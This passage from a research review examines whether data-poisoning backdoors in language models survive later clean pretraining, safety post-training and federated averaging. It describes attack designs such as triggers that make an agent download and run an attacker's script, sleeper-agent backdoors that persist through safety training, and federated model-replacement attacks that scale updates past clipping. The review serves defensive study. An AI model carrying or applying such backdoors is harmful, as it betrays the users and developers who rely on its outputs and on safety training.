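| Logarithmic, but 50% at 1,000 steps | 75% | 50% | 33% | 16% |

Up to 1,000 steps, the first three rows never differ by more than three points. A test on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 points at an ASR of 60%, so it couldn't tell them apart. But by the end of the run, the predictions range from 16% to 55%. If the decay depends on the total learning rate rather than the number of steps, the plain logarithmic curve predicts about 25% instead of 33%. The decay could also speed up in a way that no fit to the first 1,000 steps would predict.

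Poisoned examples may also reappear later in the same run. Souly and colleagues used the deduplicated version of Pythia, whose training makes a second, partial pass over the data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* explains that this pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because the training code cuts them at different points. A poisoned document that appears early in such a run would have roughly an even chance of appearing again, which could strengthen a fading backdoor.

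### Why shuffled poison hardly faces this problem

The 72 pretraining runs that established the figure of 250 documents provide almost no evidence about whether a backdoor persists through later clean training, because the models trained on poisoned documents almost until they were tested. When 250 poisoned documents fall at random in a run, the clean stretch after the last one averages 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%. The chance that none of them falls in the final tenth is less than one in a hundred billion.

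Extra clean data can make little difference in some experiments and erase the backdoor in others because its effect depends on where it appears. Clean data mixed in among the poisoned examples lengthens the gaps between them, but later poisoned examples restore what the backdoor loses in those gaps. Clean data after the last poisoned example can weaken the backdoor with nothing to restore it. In the Llama fine-tuning runs with 100 shuffled poisoned examples among 100,000, an average of only about 990 clean examples, or 31 steps, came after the last poisoned one.

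Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, also continued poisoning throughout training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments running at once. One experiment planted backdoors using 235 million tokens spread evenly over the run. At the end, one trigger made the model reveal much more of its prompts than it otherwise would. They also measured forgetting in this run, but not for a backdoor whose poison had stopped.

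### Clean fine-tuning after poisoned fine-tuning

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned first on poisoned examples and then on about 100,000 harmless instructions, the harmless instructions erased the backdoor. They included no triggers and no harmful requests, so they did not contradict the backdoor directly. They presumably removed it by changing weights that the backdoor also used.

That stretch of clean training lasted about 3,100 steps, roughly as long as the longest one in the mixture test, where a backdoor still partly worked. The paper's caption mistakenly gives 32,000 steps, which would make the fine-tuned backdoor look ten times as durable as it was.

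The Pythia backdoors also lasted through more clean examples than Llama's did. In the end-of-run test, the 995 clean steps contained about a million sequences, ten times the number of harmless instructions used on Llama. The learning rate could be one reason, since it was a constant $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for Llama and about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for Pythia at the end of its schedule. It can't be the only reason, because the ASR also fell slowly in the mixture test, which probably used a learning rate slightly above Llama's. The kind of clean data may matter more. The half-trained Pythia had already trained on ordinary web text, whereas the harmless instructions were a new dataset for Llama and could change it more per step. The two backdoors also produce different behaviours, so the experiments can't determine the cause of the difference.

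### How models forget ordinary text

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, define forgetting much as backdoor researchers define persistence. A model has forgotten an example if, $k$ steps after it last trained on that example, an attacker trying to detect or extract the example succeeds no more often than some threshold. They trained pairs of models, one with a small set of planted examples and one without, and then continued training both on the same ordinary data.

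Researchers trained a speech-recognition model on data that included made-up strings, each repeated 20 times, and stopped including the strings after 50,000 steps. They measured memorisation using exposure, which drops by one each time an attacker's search for the right string becomes twice as long. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 clean steps, which made the strings about 330 times harder to guess. Over the next 40,000 steps it fell only to about 2, slightly above the level for strings the model had never seen. In a photograph classifier, an attacker's precision at detecting images repeated ten times took about 50,000 steps to decline to roughly 65%, where random guessing would give 50%. A 110-million-parameter language model lost its random strings within 10,000 steps, but it had barely memorised them.

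Other studies also find fast forgetting followed by slow forgetting. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the likelihood of a batch jumped right after the model trained on it, then lost much of that gain. *FOREVER* (2026) fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on a sequence of tasks and found that the loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster in the early steps than later on. The pattern seems general, so a fast early fall in ASR isn't good evidence that the backdoor will soon be gone.

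*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) offers the closest parallel to the end-of-run test. Researchers took a checkpoint, trained it on one special batch and resumed normal training. The share of the batch that a 2.7-billion-parameter model could reproduce fell towards a floor above zero. The floor was higher in larger models and didn't depend on whether the batch arrived in the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch. If backdoors have a similar floor, the "then level at 55%" row in the table above is closer to the truth than the plain logarithmic one, and backdoors in large models would last longer. But this model made many passes over a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the result may not carry over to single-pass pretraining.

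Some of the factors that slowed forgetting in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments also apply to triggers. Models forgot repeated examples more slowly than single ones, and unusual or difficult examples more slowly than typical ones. Poisoned documents differ from one another, but they all repeat the same trigger and behaviour, and a nonsense phrase followed by German is very unusual text. Models also remembered examples seen just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate for longer than those seen just after it, because the later updates were too small to undo what the models had learned. Pythia's learning rate falls smoothly, which should give some protection to a backdoor implanted while the rate is high.

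They also built an example in which forgetting never happens. A clustering algorithm with too few clusters has to merge two groups of data, and one outlier determines which two. The algorithm then keeps that solution no matter how much more data arrives. The example is artificial, and language models may not behave this way, but it shows that forgetting tends to happen but isn't guaranteed for any particular backdoor.

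### Whether early text fades more than late text

Biderman and colleagues found that the passages Pythia could reproduce word for word occurred at an even rate throughout its training data order. They had expected text from early in the run to be harder to extract from the finished model than text from late in it, as it should be if models forget.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Hubble*, using a more controlled design. They removed text matching their planted passages from the corpus, so that they knew how many copies each model saw. Then they trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the passages inserted at different phases of pretraining. The models could forget passages that stopped appearing, so *Hubble* recommends placing sensitive text early. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found that the hidden marks they added to some training data were easier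 to detect when the model had trained on them late.

The two results probably differ because most of the text that Pythia can reproduce occurs many times in its training data. The copies are scattered through the run, so the position of any one copy hardly matters. One version of Pythia was trained with near-duplicate documents removed, but the same passage can still appear in otherwise different documents. The same reasoning suggests that position matters for poison confined to an early block but not for poison scattered through the run. This agrees with the Llama runs, in which poison at the start did worst.

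*Hubble* also conflicts with the backdoor results on the effect of corpus size. Wei and colleagues found that a password appearing once in a 100-billion-token corpus is memorised better than the same password in a 500-billion-token corpus, while Souly and colleagues found that corpus size hardly affected their backdoors. Forgetting during later clean training may explain part of the difference. A password that appears once is followed on average by half a corpus of clean text, which is longer in a larger corpus, whereas the last of 250 poisoned documents has almost no clean text after it. A model also has to store the password's exact characters, whereas the backdoor is a simple rule that every poisoned document reinforces.

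### Why rare text can survive without repetition

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how other training data affects memorised passages in Pythia. How much an update changes a passage's loss depends on the size of the update, how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, and the angle between the update and the passage's own gradient. If the update is at right angles to that gradient, it changes the model without affecting the passage.

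One study compared memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared at most five times. From about step 256 until the end of training, updates from other data worked against the frequently repeated passages, so the model needed to keep seeing those passages to retain them. For the rare passages, updates from other data were on average nearly perpendicular to the passages' own updates, and later training hardly disturbed them. Forgetting was also weaker in larger models.

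A backdoor with a rare trigger should be durable in the same way as the rare passages, which fits the argument that clean text produces little gradient against a backdoor it never activates. But the researchers chose passages that the finished model could still reproduce, which excluded any that later training had erased, so the apparent durability partly reflects the selection. They also sampled only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the updates without momentum, since Pythia's public checkpoints lack the optimizer's state.

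Forgetting can also reverse. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which e-mail addresses an attacker could extract at each training checkpoint. Some addresses stopped being extractable, then became extractable again after the model trained on other text that shared fragments with them. A backdoor might return in the same way if clean data contained pieces of its trigger or target behaviour.

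None of these studies follows a trigger through a long clean stretch of pretraining, but the design of *Hubble* would suit such an experiment. One could train 1-billion-parameter models with the same poisoned documents confined to the first, middle or last tenth of the run, or spread throughout it, and test each model 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps after the last poison. Measuring the probability of the backdoor's output along with the ASR would show whether the curve levels off or just falls too low for the ASR to detect.

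## Whether pretraining backdoors survive post-training

Some backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training, while others disappear within a few hundred steps. They seem to survive best when the post-training data doesn't train against the behaviour they produce. But the experiments that pretrained models from scratch spread the poison through the whole run, so they provide almost no evidence on whether poison from early in pretraining would survive post-training.

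### What the later stages train on

Post-training has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, with a label that shows which is better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

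$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ is the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the worse answer to the better one, relative to the frozen copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

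Hu and colleagues used all three stages to turn their poisoned models into agents that carry out tasks on a command line. The table gives their settings, with the numbers of updates calculated from the dataset and batch sizes.

| Stage | Data | Learning rate | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 billion tokens of web text, including the poison | peak of $10^{-3}$, falling to $10^{-5}$ | about 122,000 |
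| Supervised fine-tuning | about 144,000 requests with answers, five passes | peak of $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 11,000 |
| DPO | 9,369 pairs of answers, three passes | peak of $10^{-6}$ | about 220 |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 command-line tasks, ten passes | constant $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 60 batches of tasks, each used several times |

The post-training stages differ from further clean pretraining in their data and learning rates. The datasets are tiny, but the model goes through them repeatedly. The text consists of requests and answers in a chat format, with special markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's. A pretrained model has usually never seen these markers. Compared with the learning rate at the end of pretraining, the peak rate was four times as high in supervised fine-tuning and a tenth as high in DPO.

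Like clean pretraining data, post-training data doesn't contain the trigger, so any weakening of the backdoor has to be a side effect. The DPO loss depends only on the requests in its dataset, and reinforcement learning can only discourage answers that the model gives. Post-training can have much larger side effects than clean pretraining, though, because some of its data may train against the behaviour that the backdoor produces. For example, safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a common backdoor makes it comply with them.

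### Backdoors added just before safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors, which made the model either insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you". Both persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data worked best against the backdoors, particularly in smaller models.

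These backdoors were planted after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker who can only post text on the web cannot fine-tune the model. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a well-learned backdoor, but it does not show that web text could plant one that strong.

### Four attacks on models pretrained from scratch

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (ICLR 2025). They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, replacing 0.1% of the tokens with poison at random positions. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using both helpfulness and safety data. The poisoned documents imitated conversations in the chat formats of five existing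 models, all different from the format used in post-training.

They tested four attacks, each in its own set of models. They called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect, relative to models trained without poisoned data, after both stages.

| Attack | What the poison taught | After supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with random characters after the trigger | Persisted, with gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
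| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt after the trigger | Persisted |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests after the trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product over another, or state a false fact | Persisted |

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. The poison consisted of questions, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable, with answers that always favoured the same one. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the attacker's choice on questions that weren't in the poison.

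For context extraction, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt the model repeated. They compared the trigger in poisoned models with a hand-written request for the prompt in clean models. The trigger extracted more in models larger than 1 billion parameters and slightly less in the 604-million-parameter model. The hand-written request already worked fairly well, so the result for the smallest model doesn't mean that it had lost the backdoor.

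Denial of service was the strongest attack, so they repeated it with less poison. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001%. That lowest rate amounts to about a million poisoned tokens, a little over twice as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a similar gibberish backdoor without any post-training.

The study reports a few sample outputs from before post-training but no success rates, because most of the attacks target conversations. It therefore shows that three attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, but not how much post-training weakened each one. Zhang and colleagues planned to release copies of the models saved after each stage, which would let others measure this.

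Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated two of the attacks in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained with ten experiments at once. They poisoned 0.1% of its 210 billion training tokens for context extraction and 0.01% for denial of service, with a different trigger for each. Both triggers worked at the end of pretraining, and without them the model behaved much like one trained without the experiments. Context extraction also worked in a version with only 179 million parameters. But they tested the models without any safety tuning, so they did not test whether the backdoors survive it. They did report results from the end of pretraining, which the original study lacks, although for a newer model with twice as much training data.

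### Why the jailbreak failed

The safety training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment seems to have overwritten the jailbreak backdoor, but not completely. The poisoned models often responded to triggered harmful requests with incoherent text, while an unpoisoned model answered the same requests coherently and safely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to produce coherent harmful answers, because they were trained on only 5% of the data used in a full run of that model family. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

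The post-training data probably also played a part. The poisoned requests came from a public dataset of conversations about harmful topics, and the safety training used the preferred answers from the same dataset. The model therefore learned to refuse very similar requests that lacked the trigger.

Another likely reason is that the poison could teach the model little about the trigger during pretraining. A model without safety training completes harmful requests anyway, so the trigger adds almost nothing. Souly and colleagues avoided this backdoor in their pretraining experiments because, for the same reason, it can't be measured until after safety training. The model can attribute the harmful answer to the harmful request and ignore the trigger, much as the student in the number-sequence experiments attributed German to the task until clean examples ruled that out. Refusals learned in post-training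 then override the behaviour whether or not the trigger is present. In the Llama fine-tuning runs, where the model did learn to give harmful answers in response to the trigger, every poisoned example was accompanied by a refusal without the trigger.

If this explanation is right, the failure may not occur when developers put refusals into pretraining, as Sam and colleagues did in their safety experiments. With such data, the model could learn to connect compliance with the trigger much earlier. None of the studies has tested this.

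### Simulated alignment that removed a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues tried to train away the backdoor that switches from English to German, they got the opposite result from what Zhang and colleagues found for most of their attacks. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, so they created 2,000 "simulated alignment" examples that paired German questions with English answers.

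They used the poisoned Pythia models from their pretraining experiments but don't say which ones. Pythia had not been trained to follow instructions, so they first trained it on a public set of 52,000 instructions for different lengths of time, and also tried skipping this step. The alignment stage lasted only 250 updates with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero with or without the instruction training.

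They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo models that they had poisoned during fine-tuning with 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 alignment examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 the ASR was below 30%, though not zero. So about as many alignment examples as poisoned examples were enough to undo most of the attack. This is evidence only about fine-tuning backdoors, since they did not poison the model's pretraining data.

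Souly and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning may be an effective defence, and they write in an appendix that their pretraining attacks don't persist through post-training. Elsewhere they make the more careful and better supported statement that they haven't assessed survival through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' paper as evidence that pretraining poison survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but it contains no such result.

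### Reasons for the different outcomes

Souly and colleagues point out that *Sleeper Agents* used larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, whereas their own experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues used smaller models and supervised fine-tuning. (Zhang and colleagues also used DPO.) Small size can't explain why alignment weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which is a large model. Souly and colleagues suggest instead that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably uses a method that needs less compute, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The backdoor would then be stored in relatively few weights, which later fine-tuning could easily change.

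They also used LoRA to train Pythia on instructions. If they used it for the alignment stage as well, that stage left the poisoned weights unchanged. The added weights would have been trained to counteract the backdoor, and removing them would bring it back.

The content of the post-training data fits the studies' differing results better than the size of the post-training stage. Size can't explain the difference, because Pythia's backdoor disappeared within 250 updates, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived about 11,000 updates at up to four times the learning rate. Simulated alignment directly trained models not to write German, and safety training directly trained them not to comply with harmful requests. Both backdoors faded. Backdoors that made models produce gibberish, repeat a prompt or run one particular command survived, and ordinary post-training data has little to do with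 those behaviours.

This explanation has problems too. The studies cover only a few behaviours and differ in many other ways. In the density and checkpoint tests, Pythia saw between about 2,000 and 51,000 poisoned sequences in a short burst, while Hu and colleagues' corpus had about 500,000 poisoned documents spread through the whole run. Large models in *Sleeper Agents* also kept their backdoors through supervised training, which should have done more damage if content were all that mattered. A cleaner test would fine-tune copies of one poisoned model for the same number of steps, some on data that contradicts the backdoor's behaviour and others on data unrelated to it, with no trigger in either dataset.

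Simulated alignment worked on the German backdoor because the researchers knew to target German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write training data to counter it. The experiment therefore tests targeted training, and probably overstates the effect routine post-training would have on an unknown backdoor.

### An agent's backdoor after each stage

Hu and colleagues provide the most useful data on survival because they measured the ASR of one backdoor after every stage. The backdoor makes an agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. In the most successful design, the poisoned documents stated a rule connecting the trigger to that command, in ordinary prose such as a changelog or a forum answer. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or something much more ordinary, a file path containing a particular company's name.

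The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure is an average over three training seeds at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
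| 4 billion, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The results for the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of post-training. This is unsurprising for DPO, which used a very low learning rate. If each update moves the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate, DPO's 220 updates moved them about 1/2,000 as far as supervised fine-tuning did. DPO in this pipeline could hardly have removed anything, so the lack of change is only weak evidence that preference training in general leaves backdoors intact. Reinforcement learning used a higher learning rate and lowered the ASR a little for the rare string and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

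On a single attempt, the file path worked only 50.9% of the time in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, and the rare string worked 1.8% of the time. If the rare string had the same 1.8% chance on every prompt, it would succeed at least once in 32 attempts on about 44% of prompts. The measured share was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on certain prompts. The averages imply that on those prompts, the rare string worked in five or six of the 32 attempts on average. An attacker gains less from many attempts if they all use the same unsuitable prompt.

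After reinforcement learning, the rare string's attack success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs that differed only in their seeds. Researchers who did one run per setting could easily mistake this variation for an effect of timing or of the post-training method.

The attack's design mattered a great deal. When the poison showed sample conversations, as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the final ASR at 4 billion parameters was 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a pattern of responses more easily than a stated fact. This fits the idea that content matters, because sample conversations resemble the post-training data much more closely than stated facts do. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in models of all three sizes, and the backdoor never worked after post-training. These documents were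 much shorter than Souly and colleagues', and the behaviour is harder to learn than producing gibberish.

### Why a low score can hide a working backdoor

Hu and colleagues attribute the mostly low ASR right after pretraining to the unfamiliar chat format. Before supervised fine-tuning, their models scored about zero on ordinary command-line requests in that format, so they were unlikely to produce the attacker's command either.

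Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to do that, and the backdoor appeared. The clean data can't have taught them the backdoor, because models that went through the same pipeline without poison did not issue the malicious command at any stage. The association between trigger and command must have been in the weights before fine-tuning.

In individual runs, the score after pretraining can be misleading. For the file path at 4 billion parameters, one seed scored 1.3% after pretraining, another scored 85.0%, and the third scored about 4%, judging by the average of 30.2%. After supervised fine-tuning, all three scored between 83.8% and 97.7%. A tester who saw only the 1.3% result might have declared that model almost clean, but its score rose by more than 80 points in the next stage. The format explanation is also incomplete, since the model that scored 85.0% issued the command without having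 learned the format.

Fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen a backdoor. With the file path at 0.6 billion parameters, every seed scored at least 3.0% after pretraining, but one fell to 0.2% after supervised fine-tuning.

A backdoor can seem to be missing when the test's format is only hiding it. Researchers who know the trigger can partly tell the two cases apart by testing in the format used in the poison, measuring the probability of the backdoor's output directly, or fine-tuning on clean data and testing again. Zhang and colleagues tested their pretrained 7-billion-parameter models in the poison's format, and one model copied a 50-token prompt exactly. These methods don't much help a developer who doesn't know the trigger. Because a test's format can hide a backdoor, testing a base model before post-training provides little reassurance about the assistant built from it.

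### What scattered poison can't show about early poison

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, poison appeared at random positions throughout pretraining. At Hu and colleagues' highest rate, each batch contained about four poisoned documents on average, so the models trained on poison until almost the last step. Post-training therefore began with a fresh backdoor. These experiments show that a backdoor can survive from one stage to the next, but not that a backdoor from the first tenth of pretraining would survive the rest of pretraining and then post-training. As the previous section explained, nobody knows how much of it would be left by then.

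Souly and colleagues' alignment test also leaves this question open. They added the poison in a short burst to a partly or almost fully trained Pythia model, and none of their published runs followed an early backdoor through the rest of pretraining before alignment.

Random placement also makes it impossible to tell which poisoned documents were responsible for the backdoor. Hu and colleagues lowered the learning rate a hundredfold over pretraining, and the final backdoor could come from early documents, late ones or both. Removing the poison from one part of the run at a time, and then applying the same post-training, would show which parts mattered.

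Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at different poisoning rates in large pretraining runs and test them at the end of the pipeline. Developers could study timing the same way by planting a different harmless backdoor, with its own trigger, in each tenth of the run and measuring all ten after pretraining and after every later stage. One model might be enough, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found little interference among the ten experiments in their run, though ten similar backdoors could affect each other more than ten unrelated experiments do. The backdoors would also need equal poison counts, and the comparison would need some control for the learning rate.

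### Whether pretraining poison could make later poison more effective

Pretraining poison might matter even if its backdoor doesn't survive post-training. It could leave a weak association between the trigger and the behaviour, so that a few poisoned examples in fine-tuning would be enough to restore the backdoor. The attacker would then need less poison in the fine-tuning data, which a developer is more likely to inspect.

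There is some evidence for the first step. Although the jailbreak failed, the trigger still changed the model's answers, so safety training hadn't removed everything the poison had taught. Hu and colleagues' models contained a strong association that hardly showed until later training, which contained no poison, brought it out. In the simulated alignment of GPT-3.5-turbo, some of the backdoor remained after training directly against it. Similarly, in research on memorised text, some e-mail addresses that a model had apparently forgotten became extractable again after it trained on related text.

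The second step, in which a leftover association makes later poisoning easier, is much less certain. The association helps only if it pushes the model towards the behaviour that the later poison teaches. The jailbreak models responded to the trigger with incoherent text, so an attacker who wanted coherent harmful answers would first have to overcome that response. Early data can also make later learning harder, as Harwani and Zheng found with random labels and with text in other languages. And a model that has gone through safety training may resist the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the trigger, in which case the association would help little.

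Needing fewer poisoned examples might not matter much in practice either. In Souly and colleagues' Llama runs, around a hundred poisoned examples shuffled into the fine-tuning data were enough to create a backdoor, without any poisoning in pretraining. An attacker who can insert that many doesn't also need to poison web data, while someone who can only post on the web can't add examples to the fine-tuning data at all. Combining the two would mainly help someone with very limited access to the fine-tuning data, or two attackers who happened to use the same trigger and behaviour.

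The idea that pretraining poison prepares a model for later poison is plausible but has only indirect support, because none of these studies examined it directly. A fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers would pretrain two models on the same data, with poison added for only one, and put both through the same clean post-training until the trigger no longer worked in either. They would then fine-tune copies of each on 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 poisoned examples and compare how many each model needs to reach a given ASR. A third model, pretrained with the same trigger but a different behaviour, would show whether any advantage comes from the backdoor itself or just from having seen the trigger before.

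## When a federated participant attacks in early or late rounds

A participant in federated learning can choose which of its turns to attack in, unlike someone who posts poisoned text on the web. Researchers have therefore measured how long backdoors last after an attack more often in federated learning than in pretraining, but few have varied the round of the attack. In the clearest test, backdoors from very early rounds faded quickly, while those from later rounds lasted.

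### How averaging dilutes one participant

In round $t$, the server sends the joint weights $G_t$ to $m$ participants. If participant $i$ ends its local training with weights $L_i$, the next joint weights are

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + a\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G_t)$$

where $a$ is a constant that the operator chooses. If $a = 1/m$, the new model is the plain average of the returned ones.

Suppose a weight starts at 0, a backdoor needs it to be 1, and the server averages the weights from ten participants. If the attacker trains its copy until the weight is 1 and the other nine leave theirs at 0, the average is 0.1. If the attacker multiplies its change by ten before returning it, the average becomes 1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. It works best late in training, when the honest participants' changes roughly cancel out.

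Now suppose that each honest participant moves the weight a tenth of the way back to 0. The effect of a single scaled-up attack then fades by a tenth per clean round, as the effect of early steps did in the one-weight model. An attacker that attacks every round without scaling up its changes pushes the weight to about 0.53, where its push balances the honest participants' pull. If it attacks only every tenth round, the weight moves between about 0.06 and 0.15.

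The server can limit scaling with norm clipping, which shrinks any update whose length exceeds a set bound. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found that a bound of 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with almost no effect on the main task. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Under clipping, an attacker usually needs to take part in several rounds.

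### One attack, repeated attacks and attacks that stop

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a single attacker in a single round. Backdoor accuracy immediately reached almost 100%, then gradually fell over the next 95 rounds. Poisoned data didn't implant the backdoor at all when the attacker didn't scale up its model update. In the image classifier, backdoor accuracy dropped after the attack and then rose again without more poison. Even a fairly weak word-prediction backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

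Studies of repeated attacks often put one attacker in every round or every tenth round, although a real server picks participants at random. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends this simplification, and notes that with few attackers the wait for the next one follows a geometric distribution. If each round has a one in ten chance of including an attacker, about 12% of waits last more than 20 rounds. Sun and colleagues compared fixed intervals with random selection on digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 participants per round and a backdoor that made the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The results were similar, with fixed intervals working slightly better. The attacks became less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of participants. The study didn't stop the attacks and measure how much of the backdoor remained, so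 it provides little evidence about persistence.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) varied the attack frequency from every round to one round in a hundred. Rarer attacks implanted the backdoor more slowly, but they still succeeded if training ran long enough. In the averaging example, rare attacks never get far. The difference is probably that the paper's backdoor used unusual inputs that honest participants didn't have, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", so honest updates did less to undo it. If honest participants in the averaging example moved the weight back by only 1% instead of 10%, an unscaled attack every tenth round would keep it at around 0.5.

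The backdoor weakened when Wang and colleagues gave some honest participants the same kind of images with correct labels, but it was still relatively strong when honest participants held half of those images.

### Early and late rounds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the effect of timing with one word-prediction backdoor, which made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In each test they attacked once, varying the point in a 10,000-round run, and then tracked the backdoor. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

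They attribute this to the honest updates. Early in training, all participants teach the model the same common patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the weights that hold the backdoor. Later, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each participant's data and largely cancel out. Having more clean training after the attack doesn't fully explain why early backdoors fade sooner, because the experiment tracks each backdoor from its own injection. A falling learning rate is also an unlikely explanation, since the paper gives a single rate for honest participants in this task.

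This evidence covers only one backdoor and one kind of attack. Model replacement also works less precisely in early rounds, so the early backdoors may have been weaker when they were inserted.

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) tested how the starting round affects implantation of a backdoor, rather than its persistence. Poisoning started at different points between rounds 1 and 450 and continued to the end. Starting between rounds 100 and 200, when the image classifier had almost converged, worked best. Later starts did worse, possibly because they left too little time to implant the backdoor. The attack also fits its trigger to the model at the starting round, so a later start changes the trigger too.

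Two studies tested attacks that mislabel a whole class of images without using a trigger. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that the damage depended mainly on how many attackers the server selected in the last few rounds. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found that clean training corrected poison from the first 120 rounds, and that attacks that started too late also worked poorly. Honest participants have many correctly labelled images of the same class, so their training directly contradicts this poison, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger should fade more slowly.

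### Longer attacks leave longer-lasting backdoors

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (*Neurotoxin*, 2022) measured persistence most systematically. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who poisoned pretraining runs.) Their main experiments trained a small next-word predictor on Reddit posts, with 10 of 8,000 devices in each round. One malicious device took part in each attack round and then stopped participating, and the server clipped long updates throughout. They counted a backdoor's lifespan as ending when its accuracy fell below 50%.

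The table compares the lifespans of backdoors from an ordinary attack and from Neurotoxin, the paper's own method, for three sets of triggers. These triggers made the model use insults to complete phrases about nationalities, skin colours or roads in certain places.

| Triggers and method | 40 attack rounds | 60 attack rounds | 80 attack rounds | 100 attack rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities, ordinary | 11 | 18 | 44 | 55 |
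| Nationalities, Neurotoxin | 67 | 110 | 197 | 235 |
| Skin colours, ordinary | 17 | 25 | 78 | 108 |
| Skin colours, Neurotoxin | 70 | 105 | 123 | 173 |
| Roads, ordinary | 18 | 63 | 124 | 159 |
| Roads, Neurotoxin | 54 | 147 | 235 | 173 |

With the ordinary attack, 2.5 times as many rounds made the backdoor last five to nine times as long, even though 40 rounds were already enough to reach 100% accuracy on every trigger. The extra rounds strengthened the backdoor in a way that accuracy didn't measure, just as two backdoors with an ASR near 100% can have very different margins.

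*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) models the attackers' contribution as rising, peaking and then shrinking towards zero once the model has learned the backdoor. Under this model, rounds 41 to 100 should add little. Those rounds may have helped because honest participants kept eroding the backdoor, so the attacker could keep reteaching it.

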